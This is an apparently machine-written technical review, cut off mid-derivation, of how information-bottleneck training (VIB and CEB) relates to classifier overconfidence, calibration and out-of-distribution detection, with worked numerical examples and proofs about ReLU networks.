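# Information-Bottleneck Training, Classifier Overconfidence and Out-of-Distribution Detection

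## Background: confidence, unfamiliar inputs and the information bottleneck

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that learns from labelled examples to sort each picture into one of a fixed list of classes. It also assigns a class to pictures that belong to none of them, often with high confidence. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising such pictures so that a person or another system can take over. The information bottleneck is a principle for training networks to keep the part of the input that predicts the label and discard the rest. Some researchers report that bottleneck training makes unfamiliar inputs easier to detect, while others argue that it discards information needed to detect them. Both sides rely on a few quantities from statistics and information theory.

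### From logits to confidence

For each input, the last layer of a classifier produces one real number per class, the logit. A higher logit means stronger evidence for that class. The softmax function turns the logits a₁, …, a_K into probabilities:

p_k = exp(a_k) / (exp(a₁) + … + exp(a_K))

Exponentials are positive, and dividing each by their total makes the K results sum to one. The largest result is the softmax confidence, also called the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

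Suppose a classifier has three classes, cat, dog and horse, and gives a photo of a cat the logits 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, which total 58.3, so the probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. A photo of a lorry then gets the logits −3, −6 and −7. All three are low, as they should be for a picture that fits none of the classes. But softmax depends only on the differences between logits, which are the same as before, so the classifier labels the lorry a cat with 93.6% confidence. It has no "none of these" class, and the probabilities of the three classes must sum to 100%. The 93.6% is therefore its estimate of the probability that the picture shows a cat, assuming that it shows a cat, a dog or a horse.

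In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attributed much of the overconfidence to the softmax's exponential, which grows so fast that small increases in the logits change the probabilities greatly. (Doubling the logits in the cat example to 8, 2 and 0 raises the confidence to 99.7%.) When they fed random noise to a network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the network's average confidence was 91%.

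A second common summary is the predictive entropy, H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k, which measures how widely the probability spreads over the classes. It is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits when three classes are equally likely. The cat photo and the lorry both have an entropy of 0.40 bits, because entropy depends only on the probabilities, which do not preserve the absolute size of the logits.

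### What counts as unfamiliar

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. In classification, OOD usually means that the input's true class was absent from training. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark suite, formally defines a distribution as OOD if some region holds nearly all of its probability and practically none of the training distribution's. It counts a blurred photo of a dog as ID for a dog classifier, because the label still applies even though the style of the picture has shifted.

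Some OOD inputs are much harder to detect than others. Far OOD inputs are obviously different from the training data, such as handwritten digits shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. Near OOD inputs look similar to the training data but come from another dataset. The usual pair is CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small colour photographs with different classes. Adjacent OOD inputs come from held-out classes of the same dataset. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) introduced this last term in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* They give the example of facial expressions, where a detector may have to reject a face it has accepted before because its new expression was missing from training. Researchers in the neighbouring field of open-set recognition had earlier used similar tests, splitting the classes of one dataset into known and unknown, as Yang, Wang and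 colleagues (2022) describe in *OpenOOD*, the first version of the benchmark suite.

There is no fixed border between near and far. For ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 varied classes, Zhang and colleagues could not separate the two by meaning, so they used how well existing detectors performed, and classed the image sets iNaturalist and OpenImage-O as far. A survey, *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), lists both as near. Two "near-OOD" results are therefore comparable only if they use the same datasets.

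### Calibration, and where it stops

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy: of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write this as P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p, where Ŷ is the predicted class and P̂ the confidence. To estimate the departure from this ideal, one groups n test predictions into bins B₁, …, B_M by confidence and averages the gaps, which gives the expected calibration error:

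ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m)|

Guo and colleagues found that on CIFAR-100, a small network from the 1990s was well calibrated, while a 110-layer network's confidence far exceeded its accuracy. They suggested that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce the training loss further only by raising its confidence.

That finding describes the networks of 2017, and later ones are better calibrated. *VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2021 comparison in which vision transformers, a newer architecture, combined high accuracy with good calibration. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks and found that classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch.

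However, a classifier that is calibrated on ID data can still have high confidence on other inputs. Suppose the cat-dog-horse classifier is tested on 1,000 ID photos. It has 95% confidence on 600 of them and gets 570 right, and it has 70% confidence on the other 400 and gets 280 right, so its ECE is zero. Suppose it then classifies 200 photos of lorries, each with 95% confidence. Its ECE on the test set is still zero because the lorries are not in that set, but only 71% of its 800 answers with 95% confidence are right. Overconfidence therefore means confidence above accuracy on ID inputs and any high confidence on OOD inputs, where none of the available answers is correct.

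The standard fix for the first form is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a single number T tuned on held-out ID data. With T = 2, the confidence on the cat photo falls from 93.6% to 73.6%, and the confidence on the lorry also falls to 73.6%.

Experiments support the example. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared several methods for estimating uncertainty, including temperature scaling and ensembles of ten networks. After training on MNIST digits, most of the methods gave confident predictions on pictures of letters. On corrupted photographs, temperature scaling kept the ECE low when the corruption was mild, but the ECE rose significantly as the corruption grew. In one test, however, where CIFAR-10 classifiers were shown street-number images, temperature scaling produced the highest predictive entropy of any method, which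 is the desired response. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, warns that ensembles can fail confidently when the meaning of the input changes severely.

Improving one kind of reliability can worsen the other. Roschewitz and colleagues found that better calibration on shifted data often came with worse calibration on ID data. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (Huang, 2026) treats ID calibration and low confidence on OOD examples as conflicting aims. It uses a separate training penalty for each, and a third mechanism that lets the model abstain where they conflict.

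### Scoring a detector

A detector assigns each input a score and flags the input as out-of-distribution when the score crosses a threshold. A post-hoc detector computes this score from a trained network. The simplest one uses softmax confidence as the score and flags inputs whose confidence falls below the threshold.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the detector ranks a random OOD input as more unusual than a random ID input. It doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, and random ranking would give 50% on average. Suppose five ID inputs have confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.92, 0.85 and 0.60, and four OOD inputs have confidences of 0.95, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.40. A pair is ordered correctly when the OOD input has the lower confidence. The OOD input at 0.95 has lower confidence than two of the ID inputs, the one at 0.70 lower than four, and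 the other two lower than all five. So 2 + 4 + 5 + 5 = 16 of the 5 × 4 = 20 pairs are ordered correctly, and the AUROC is 80%.

FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of OOD inputs that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept at least 95% of ID inputs. A lower value is better. With only five ID inputs, "at least 95%" means all five, so the threshold is 0.60. Two of the four OOD inputs score above it, so FPR@95 is 50%.

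This assumes that ID is the "positive" class, and papers differ on that. Yang, Wang and colleagues counted ID inputs as positive in 2022, but Zhang and colleagues counted OOD inputs as positive in the next version of the same suite. Applied literally, the second convention requires a threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs. Here that means all four, so the detector flags every input that scores 0.95 or lower. Three of the five ID inputs become false alarms, and the same scores now give an FPR@95 of 60%. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical-imaging benchmark, mixes the conventions by treating OOD as positive but setting the FPR@95 threshold by the share of ID data. The definition to remember is the one in *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey: the proportion of OOD samples that the detector mistakes for ID. AUROC avoids the problem because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, swapping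 the classes and reversing the sign of the score leaves it unchanged.

High confidence on OOD inputs and poor detection of them are related but separate failings. The digit classifier that averaged 91% confidence on noise still reached an AUROC of 90% on it, because its confidence on real digits was usually higher still. Confidence can also fail to rank ID inputs above OOD ones. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs of scenes. Its AUROC was 40.7%, below the 50% expected from chance. With 95% of ID inputs accepted, it detected only 14% of the scenes, an FPR@95 of 86%.

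### Information, sufficiency and minimality

The entropy formula applies to any random variable, not only to a classifier's output. H(Y) is the uncertainty about a label Y before one sees anything, and H(Y|Z) is the average uncertainty that remains once one knows Z. The difference is the mutual information:

I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z) = average of log [p(y,z) / (p(y) p(z))]

The mutual information between two variables is zero when they are independent. It is an average over a distribution, and when training a classifier, that is the distribution of the training data. Inputs that never occur in that distribution therefore contribute nothing to the mutual information.

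Let X be the input, Y its label and Z the representation, or code, that the network computes from X and uses to predict Y. In *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck*, Federici, Dutta and colleagues (2020) call Z sufficient for Y if I(X;Y|Z) = 0, or equivalently I(Y;Z) = I(X;Y), which means that X adds no information about Y once Z is known. A perfect copy of the input is always sufficient, so sufficiency alone does not require compression. A sufficient code is minimal if it retains as little other information about X as possible.

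To state "as little else" exactly, expand the information that X and Y jointly carry about Z in two orders:

I(X,Y;Z) = I(Y;Z) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(Y;Z|X)

The network computes Z from X alone, perhaps with some random noise, so once X is known the label carries no further information about Z and the last term is zero. What remains is

I(X;Z) = I(X;Z|Y) + I(Y;Z)

The first part is label-irrelevant information, which is the information the code carries about the input beyond its label. Federici and colleagues call this superfluous. The second part is label-relevant information. A sufficient code is minimal when it carries as little label-irrelevant information as possible.

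In a toy dataset, every training picture shows a circle or a square in red or blue, all four combinations are equally likely, and the label is the shape. A code that copies the picture holds 1 relevant bit (the shape) and 1 irrelevant bit (the colour). A code that records only the shape holds just the relevant bit, so it is both sufficient and minimal. A full copy of a green circle preserves the unfamiliar colour, but a code that ignores colour represents the green circle identically to a red one. If the input is a triangle instead, the bit counts don't determine how a code will represent it, because they are averages over a distribution that contains no triangles.

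Which information in an input is irrelevant depends on the label. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) uses recorded speech as an example. The sound of the voice can be discarded when the label is a transcript, but not when it is the speaker's identity.

### The bottleneck objective

Most distributions have no exact minimal sufficient code, according to the review *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023). The information bottleneck (IB) replaces the exact requirement with a trade-off. In the form that Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) use in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, training looks for the code that maximises

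I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X)

The first term rewards information about the label, and the second penalises information about the input. At β = 0 the objective does not encourage compression. A large β pushes the code towards carrying no information about the input.

Papers differ in which term of the objective they weight. Tishby and colleagues minimise I(Z;X) − β I(Z;Y), with β on prediction, so a large β means little compression. Yang, Yu and Desell follow this older convention, while most work on the variational method below puts the weight on compression. The two weights are reciprocals, so 0.001 in one convention is 1,000 in the other. From here on, "compression strength" means how heavily training penalises information about the input, whatever symbol a paper uses, and β stands for it.

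### A loss that a network can minimise

Nobody can compute these mutual informations directly for images and deep networks, so Alemi and colleagues optimise a bound on the objective instead. Their method, the variational information bottleneck (VIB), has three parts. A random encoder p(z|x) maps each input to a distribution over codes, usually a Gaussian with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), and the network draws a code from it. A decoder q(y|z) predicts the label from the code. Compression is measured against a reference distribution r(z) over codes, often the standard Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in each dimension.

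The derivation uses one fact twice. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q), is the average of log(p/q) under p, and it is never negative.

The first bound concerns prediction. By definition,

I(Z;Y) = E[log p(y|z)] + H(Y)

where E denotes an average. The true p(y|z) requires an integral over all possible inputs, so the decoder q takes its place. Since KL(p(y|z)‖q(y|z)) ≥ 0, the substitution can only lower the average:

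I(Z;Y) ≥ E[log q(y|z)] + H(Y)

H(Y) depends on the data and not on the network, so training can ignore it.

The second bound concerns compression. Here

I(Z;X) = E[log p(z|x)] − E[log p(z)]

and the difficult piece is p(z), the overall distribution of codes across all inputs. The reference r(z) replaces it. Since KL(p(z)‖r(z)) ≥ 0, this substitution can only raise the total:

I(Z;X) ≤ E[ KL(p(z|x)‖r(z)) ]

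The gap between the two sides is KL(p(z)‖r(z)) itself, so the bound is loose when the reference fits the actual codes badly.

Subtracting β times the second bound from the first gives a lower limit on the IB objective. With the sign reversed and the average taken over N training examples, it becomes a loss to minimise:

J = (1/N) Σₙ { E[−log q(yₙ|z)] + β KL(p(z|xₙ)‖r(z)) }

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, computed on a randomly drawn code z. Writing z = μ(x) + σ(x)·ε, with ε drawn from a standard Gaussian, makes the randomness independent of the network's weights, so gradients can pass through μ and σ during training.

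The KL term for a single input is its rate, R(x). For a Gaussian encoder with independent dimensions and a standard Gaussian reference it has a closed form, in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits):

R(x) = ½ Σ_k (μ_k² + σ_k² − 1 − ln σ_k²)

For a two-dimensional code with means 1.5 and −0.5 and standard deviations 0.5 and 0.8, the first dimension contributes ½(2.25 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) = 1.443 and the second ½(0.25 + 0.64 − 1 + 0.446) = 0.168, so the rate is 1.61 nats, or 2.32 bits. The rate averaged over the data is the upper bound on I(Z;X) from the derivation.

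The rate can also be computed for a single input at test time, without a label. *Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and Dillon, 2018) therefore proposed it as an OOD score and tested it on pictures of clothing. If an unfamiliar input raises the first mean in the example from 1.5 to 4, the rate rises to 8.49 nats and the input stands out. But if an input activates none of the features the encoder has learned, the encoder may give it mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its rate is then zero, lower than that of any familiar input with an informative code. Either outcome is possible because the loss constrains the rate only on training data.

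Bottleneck training discards information that is irrelevant to the label. This could make unfamiliar inputs easier to recognise if that information obscures the signs that an input is unfamiliar, or harder if it contains those signs.

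## Proofs that softmax confidence can rise far from the training data

The lorry in the earlier example received high confidence because softmax ignores the absolute size of the logits. In ReLU networks, a very common type, such overconfidence is unavoidable far enough from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the network's confidence as close to 100% as one likes.

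### Why the confidence tends to one

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) computes max(0, t), so it passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as no unit in a network switches on or off, the whole network computes a linear function plus a constant. A ReLU network therefore divides the space of inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region its logits are

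f(x) = Vx + a

where V has one row of slopes per class and a holds one constant per class. This also holds for networks with convolutional layers, residual layers and the usual kinds of pooling.

Now take an input x and move along the ray αx, with α growing from 1 upwards. The regions are convex, which means that the straight line between two points of a region stays inside it. A ray that has left a region can therefore never return to it, and since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one of them for good. From there on, the logit of class k is α⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k, where v_k is the k-th row of V, so every logit changes linearly with α. Let k* be the class whose logit has the largest slope. Its softmax probability is

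1 / (1 + Σ_{l≠k*} exp(α⟨v_l − v_k*, x⟩ + a_l − a_k*))

The factor that multiplies α is negative in every exponent, so each exponential shrinks towards zero and the probability tends to one.

The theorem's only condition is that no region's V contains two identical rows. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak because a normally trained network would hardly ever violate it. "Almost any" excludes the directions in which two classes tie for the largest slope.

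A network small enough to calculate by hand shows both the rule and its exceptions. It has two inputs and two hidden units, h₁ = max(0, x₁ − 1) and h₂ = max(0, x₂). The logit of class A is 0.2h₁ and that of class B is 0.2h₂. For the input (2, 1) and its multiples, the network gives:

| Scale α | Input | h₁ and h₂ | Logits of A and B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 50% |
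| 10 | (20, 10) | 19 and 10 | 3.8 and 2.0 | 85.8% |
| 100 | (200, 100) | 199 and 100 | 39.8 and 20.0 | over 99.9999% |

The classifier's confidence is close to 50% on the original input and almost 100% on the same input multiplied by 100. With temperature scaling, confidence still approaches 100%, but the input must be scaled further to reach the same level. With T = 2, the gap between the logits at scale 100 falls from 19.8 to 9.9, which still gives a confidence of 99.995%.

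Along the direction (1, 1), the logits of the two classes grow at the same rate from scale 1 onwards, so class B keeps a lead of exactly 0.2 and a probability of 55%. Even the slightest change in direction makes the rates differ. Along (−1, −1), both hidden units are off, so V consists of two identical rows of zeros and the confidence stays at 50% however far one goes. A region like this prevents confidence from rising only along rays that eventually stay inside it.

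Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, which do not become overconfident far from the training data. Their hidden units respond to an input's closeness to the training points. When an input is far from every training point, these responses fade and the probability of each of the K classes approaches 1/K. The overconfidence therefore depends on the architecture, not on softmax alone.

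### Bounded inputs and nearby inputs

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1. It also does not give the confidence at ordinary scales, where near and adjacent OOD inputs lie.

The construction behind the proof nevertheless works on image classifiers. Hein and colleagues looked for the smallest factor by which they had to multiply a random noise image to bring a network's confidence to 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for one trained on street numbers. They then moved the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, and confidence stayed above 95% on at least 98.7% of them. The theorem does not guarantee this result, which was observed on these particular networks.

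Training can push the overconfident region further away. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give low confidence on noise images, including noise they had altered to maximize confidence. The median factor rose to 3 × 10¹⁵ for the digit network and to 45 for CIFAR-10, but stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 network's AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 test images from street numbers, a far-OOD case, rose from 85.0% to 98.1%. For separating them from CIFAR-100 images, the near-OOD case, it went from 85.6% to 85.2%.

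The position of the artificial outliers matters too. Lee and colleagues trained a small network on two clusters of points in a square spanning −50 to 50 on each axis. When they spread 100 outliers over the whole square and trained the network to have low confidence on them, it remained overconfident in some areas near the clusters. When they drew the 100 outliers from the smaller square between −20 and 20, the network was confident only on the clusters within the larger square. Confidence may rise again outside the larger square, but this does no harm if inputs can never leave it.

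Some real inputs, such as time, have no upper limit. Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, predicted the stage of the disease from a brain scan and its date. They extended the theorem to inputs in which only some of the features grow. The fixed features add a constant to the first layer, so the network behaves like a ReLU network with different constants. After training on scans from 2005 to 2008, an ordinary network had an ECE of 0.10 on other scans from those years and 0.52 on scans from 2016 to 2022. The network also classified the later scans much less accurately, so the rise in ECE shows that confidence did not fall along with accuracy, but it does not show that the network had reached the theorem's limit. The later test set also had only 92 scans.

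### Ensembles, entropy and newer architectures

A common remedy for overconfidence is to average the predictions of several networks, or of one network run repeatedly with random units switched off, and to measure how much the predictions disagree. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, proved that this remedy also has a limitation. If one feature of the input grows while the others stay fixed, and every network's final region has a V without zero entries, four measures settle at fixed values: softmax confidence, predictive entropy, the variance of the class probabilities across networks, and the mutual information between the label and the choice of network.

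For a single network whose classes have different slopes along the growing feature, the fixed value is full confidence in one class. Several networks can become certain of different classes. If two networks do so, their average is 50% for each class, and both the entropy and the mutual information settle at 1 bit, the maximum for two classes, so a detector would flag the input. The result therefore rules out uncertainty that keeps growing with distance, but not detection. Its assumption fails where a decision boundary runs parallel to the growing feature. In a two-dimensional toy dataset, Ulmer and Cinà found zero entries at about 6.3% of the points they plotted.

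Both proofs depend on ReLU, but many newer networks use GELU, a similar but smooth function. Ulmer and Cinà left that case open. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports that the output of one GELU network diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit grows linearly on one side and flattens to zero on the other. This agrees with the ReLU result but does not prove it for GELU networks in general.

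Layer normalisation rescales a layer's activations separately for each input, which removes most of the effect of the input's size. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) studied infinitely wide networks trained to convergence with a squared-error loss. Without a layer norm, some training sets make the network's expected output grow without limit. With a single layer norm anywhere in the network, the expected output stays bounded for every training set. Ziomek and colleagues also showed that some weights that minimise the training loss still allow arbitrarily large outputs, so the guarantee depends on how training proceeds.

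Transformers normally contain layer norms, so Hein and colleagues' theorem does not cover them. But a network with bounded outputs can still be very confident, since a gap of 10 between two logits is enough for 99.995% confidence. The squared-error loss also differs from the usual classification loss.

### Why softmax confidence still detects many unfamiliar images

Softmax confidence is still useful as a detector in practice, even though it can rise as an input is scaled up. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) reports that it reaches AUROCs of 75% to 99% on common image benchmarks, and that methods designed to capture uncertainty typically add only 1 to 5 points. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu argue that scaling is a poor model of how images become unfamiliar, since a digit with brighter pixels is arguably still a digit.

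Pearce and colleagues' explanation starts from the features in the last hidden layer, which the final layer multiplies by one weight vector per class to obtain the logits. Lengthening the feature vector spreads the logits apart, so its length acts like an inverse temperature. Training tunes the features to patterns that distinguish the known classes. An image without those patterns activates the features weakly or in unusual combinations, which lowers the confidence. To test this, they trained a network on digits reduced to 9 × 9 black-and-white pixels and gave it about 100 million random images. The images it classified with the highest confidence were noisy, but all contained digit-like shapes.

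Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a similar tendency across eight image and text datasets. The more easily a separate classifier could tell shifted inputs from training inputs, the closer the network's predictions came to the class frequencies in the training data, which is the best prediction possible without seeing the input. The features of shifted inputs lay partly outside the directions the later layers respond to, so they shrank from layer to layer until the network's constants dominated its output. Inputs designed to fool the network were an exception.

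These findings do not contradict the theorem. The theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit, whereas Kang and colleagues' theoretical analysis considers only inputs of length 1 or less.

Pearce and colleagues also estimated how much of the remaining error comes from the kind of extrapolation that the theorem describes. They trained a network on each of five image datasets and used the other four as OOD inputs. Predictive entropy reached an average AUROC of 88.4%. A density model, which estimates how common a feature vector is among the training data, reached 92.6% on the same features. They attributed the 4.2-point difference to softmax extrapolation and ambiguity between known classes. They attributed the 7.4 points between the density model and a perfect score to feature overlap, where ID and OOD inputs receive the same features. Overlap accounted for 0.5 points on MNIST and 17.5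 on CIFAR-100. This division assumes that the density model is nearly perfect, so it may overstate the overlap.

Overlap matters more than extrapolation in the dispute about bottlenecks, because a detector that receives only the code cannot distinguish two inputs with the same code.

### What common OOD scores measure

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a better score cannot fix this. Softmax scores measure uncertainty about which known label fits, and feature-based scores measure distance from the training features. Neither quantity is the probability that an input comes from a different distribution.

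A classifier can be uncertain about some ID inputs, such as ImageNet photos that show objects from several classes. Softmax-type scores separated these photos from images of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. A classifier can also be confident about some OOD inputs. Across 14 ImageNet classifiers, scores computed from the logits had an average FPR@95 above 60%. Distance in feature space fails when training did not require the network to learn the relevant difference. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a feature vector lies from the nearest class centre relative to the spread of the training features, had an AUROC of 53.7%.

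They extend the argument to ensembles and density models. Disagreement between an ensemble's networks shrinks as the training data grow, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. For density models, they give an example in which each input is a single number. ID inputs follow a Gaussian centred at 0 and OOD inputs follow one centred at 2, both with variance 1. The correct density model is centred at 0 and treats numbers equally far above and below 0 as equally unusual. Direct calculation gives it an AUROC of 85.5%. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, ranks larger numbers as more unusual and has an AUROC of 92.1%, but choosing it would require knowing where the OOD inputs lie.

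The size of the unavoidable error is less certain. To estimate it, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate ID from OOD features, using examples of both. Even for the largest network they tested, more than 5% error remained on a difficult set of unknown ImageNet-like classes. They call this error irreducible, but the limit applies only to linear separation, and a non-linear detector might do better. Their argument shows that the usual scores come without a guarantee, but not that they fail on every task. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the scores sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks.

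### Whether a bottleneck changes the theorem

None of these proofs covers an information bottleneck. The short derivation below uses the linear growth along a ray and the formula for the rate, and is not a published theorem. It assumes a VIB with a ReLU encoder for the code mean μ(x), a standard Gaussian reference and a linear decoder.

In the formula for the rate, each dimension of the code contributes ½μ² + ½(σ² − 1 − ln σ²). The second part is never negative, and it is zero when σ = 1. Therefore

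R(x) ≥ ½‖μ(x)‖²

In the last region of a ray, the code mean is μ(αx) = αm + c for fixed vectors m and c, so

R(αx) ≥ ½‖αm + c‖²

Unless m is zero, the rate grows at least with the square of α.

The decoder gives class k the logit w_k·z + b_k, where z = μ + σε is the randomly drawn code. The lead of class k* over class l is then

α(w_k* − w_l)·m + constant + (w_k* − w_l)·(σε)

If σ stays bounded, so does the spread of the random term, while the first term grows linearly. If a single class has the largest w_k·m, its probability therefore tends to one, even when averaged over many codes. The bottleneck does not prevent this overconfidence, but it provides a second score that grows without limit on the same inputs.

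The earlier small network shows the difference when h₁ and h₂ are used as the means of a two-dimensional code with σ = 1. At scale 1, the rate is 1 nat and the average probability of class A is 50%. These rise to 230.5 nats and 85.5% at scale 10, and to 24,800.5 nats and practically 100% at scale 100. The most distant of the three inputs is therefore the most familiar by softmax confidence but the most unusual by rate.

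Compression strength affects how fast these quantities grow but not their limits. If stronger compression halves every code mean and the decoder doubles its weights, the average logits stay the same. The lower bound on the rate falls to a quarter but still grows with α². The feature vector of an ordinary ReLU classifier also lengthens along the ray, and its squared length would flag the same inputs, so the rate's advantage does not come from discarding information. The bottleneck adds a reference distribution, which gives that length a common scale.

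The conclusion about confidence fails when the code noise grows with distance. Suppose σ = α in both dimensions of the example. At large scales, class A leads by about 0.2α on average, with a standard deviation of 0.28α. The classifier then picks A for about 76% of the drawn codes and B for the rest, nearly always with very high confidence, so the average probability of A levels off at about 76%. If σ grows faster than the mean, the average tends to 50%. This limit on confidence disappears if the classifier uses only the mean code at test time.

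Hoffmann and Klein reduce overconfidence in a similar way, but they put the randomness in the last layer's weights instead of in a code. The spread of the logits then grows in proportion to the size of the features, and averaging over that spread lowered the ordinary network's ECE on the later scans from 0.52 to 0.38.

The conclusion about the rate fails when the code mean stops growing. Along the direction (−1, −1) in the example, both means and the rate stay at zero, whereas the softmax confidence is only 50%, which is low enough to flag the input. An encoder with a layer norm before its last linear layer has bounded code means, so its rate is not guaranteed to grow either.

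Images may be closer to this second case than to the ray. If the codes of unfamiliar images shrink as the features did in the experiments by Pearce and colleagues and by Kang and colleagues, their means will lie near zero, and the ½‖μ‖² part of the rate will fall with the confidence. The derivation therefore does not predict the rate of a noise image or an unknown object, and that rate has to be measured.

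## The theoretical argument that networks keep too much information

Compression affects how fast a network's confidence grows along a ray but not the level it eventually reaches, so the case for bottleneck training needs another basis. Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, starts from four failures of ordinary classifiers: they are overconfident, detect OOD inputs poorly, are fooled by adversarial examples (inputs an attacker has altered to cause a wrong answer), and can memorise randomly assigned training labels. Fischer hypothesises that all four occur because the representation retains too much information about the training data.

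To support compression for ordinary accuracy, Fischer cites a 2010 result by Shamir, Sabato and Tishby that bounds the gap between the information measured on N training examples and its true value. The bound grows in proportion to 2^I/√N, where I is the number of bits the code holds about the training inputs. Each additional bit doubles the bound, and offsetting that takes four times as many examples. This is a reason to compress if new inputs come from the training distribution, but the bound does not cover other inputs.

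The criterion of keeping only the information needed to predict the label cannot by itself explain why Fischer's more strongly compressed models failed to memorise random labels. The proposed explanation is that random labels are independent of the pictures, so I(X;Y) = 0 and a code that meets the criterion is empty. That is true of the process that generates the labels. But in a finite training set, each picture occurs once with one fixed label, so the picture completely determines the label, even if the label was chosen at random.

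### The Minimum Necessary Information point

Fischer defines the right amount of information by two conditions. The code must hold all the information that the input carries about the label, I(Y;Z) ≥ I(X;Y), and no more information about the input than that, I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). The network computes the code from the input alone, so the code cannot hold more information about the label than about the input. Together these give

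I(X;Y) ≤ I(Y;Z) ≤ I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

The chain begins and ends with the same quantity, so all its members are equal:

I(X;Y) = I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z)

This is the Minimum Necessary Information (MNI) point. A code that reaches it is sufficient and holds no label-irrelevant information. Some datasets with ambiguous labels have no such code, but common image datasets give each picture a single label, so a powerful enough network can come very close to the MNI point on the training set.

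With ten equally common classes, the uncertainty about the label before one sees the picture is

H(Y) = −10 × (1/10) log(1/10) = log 10 ≈ 2.30 nats, or 3.32 bits

The picture determines the class, so H(Y|X) = 0 and I(X;Y) = log 10, or about 3.32 bits. An uncompressed 28 × 28 greyscale picture takes up 6,272 bits. A code that recorded the class and one unrelated yes-or-no property, with both answers equally likely in every class, would hold about 4.32 bits, one more than the minimum.

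### The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck

The chain rule splits the information in a code into a label-irrelevant and a label-relevant part, I(X;Z) = I(X;Z|Y) + I(Y;Z). At the MNI point the first part is zero and the second is as large as possible. The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck (CEB) turns this into an objective by minimising

I(X;Z|Y) − γ I(Y;Z)

where γ is a positive weight on prediction. Replacing I(X;Z|Y) with I(X;Z) − I(Y;Z) gives

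I(X;Z) − (1 + γ) I(Y;Z)

which is the older form of the information bottleneck with a weight of 1 + γ on prediction. Dividing by 1 + γ and reversing the sign gives I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X), with compression strength β = 1/(1 + γ). The two objectives are therefore equivalent. Fischer reports the weight as ρ = log γ, so ρ = 0 means β = 0.5 and ρ = 5 means β ≈ 0.007. A higher ρ means weaker compression.

Fischer recommends γ = 1 for data in which every input has one label. In theory, any positive γ would work for such data, because a code can remove all label-irrelevant information and still keep everything relevant to the label. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) proves the matching result for the IB. Changing β does not produce a range of trade-offs, because the optimal codes gather at a single corner. If the inputs nearly determine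 the labels, the optima lie close to that corner. These results concern ideal codes, so when real networks behave differently at different compression strengths, the difference must come from their limited capacity, the bounds they train on or the course of training.

To make CEB trainable, Fischer bounds its first term as VIB bounds I(X;Z), except that a separate learned reference for each class, r(z|y), replaces the true distribution of codes within that class:

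I(X;Z|Y) ≤ E[ KL(p(z|x)‖r(z|y)) ]

With a decoder q(y|z) for the prediction term, and after division by γ, the loss is

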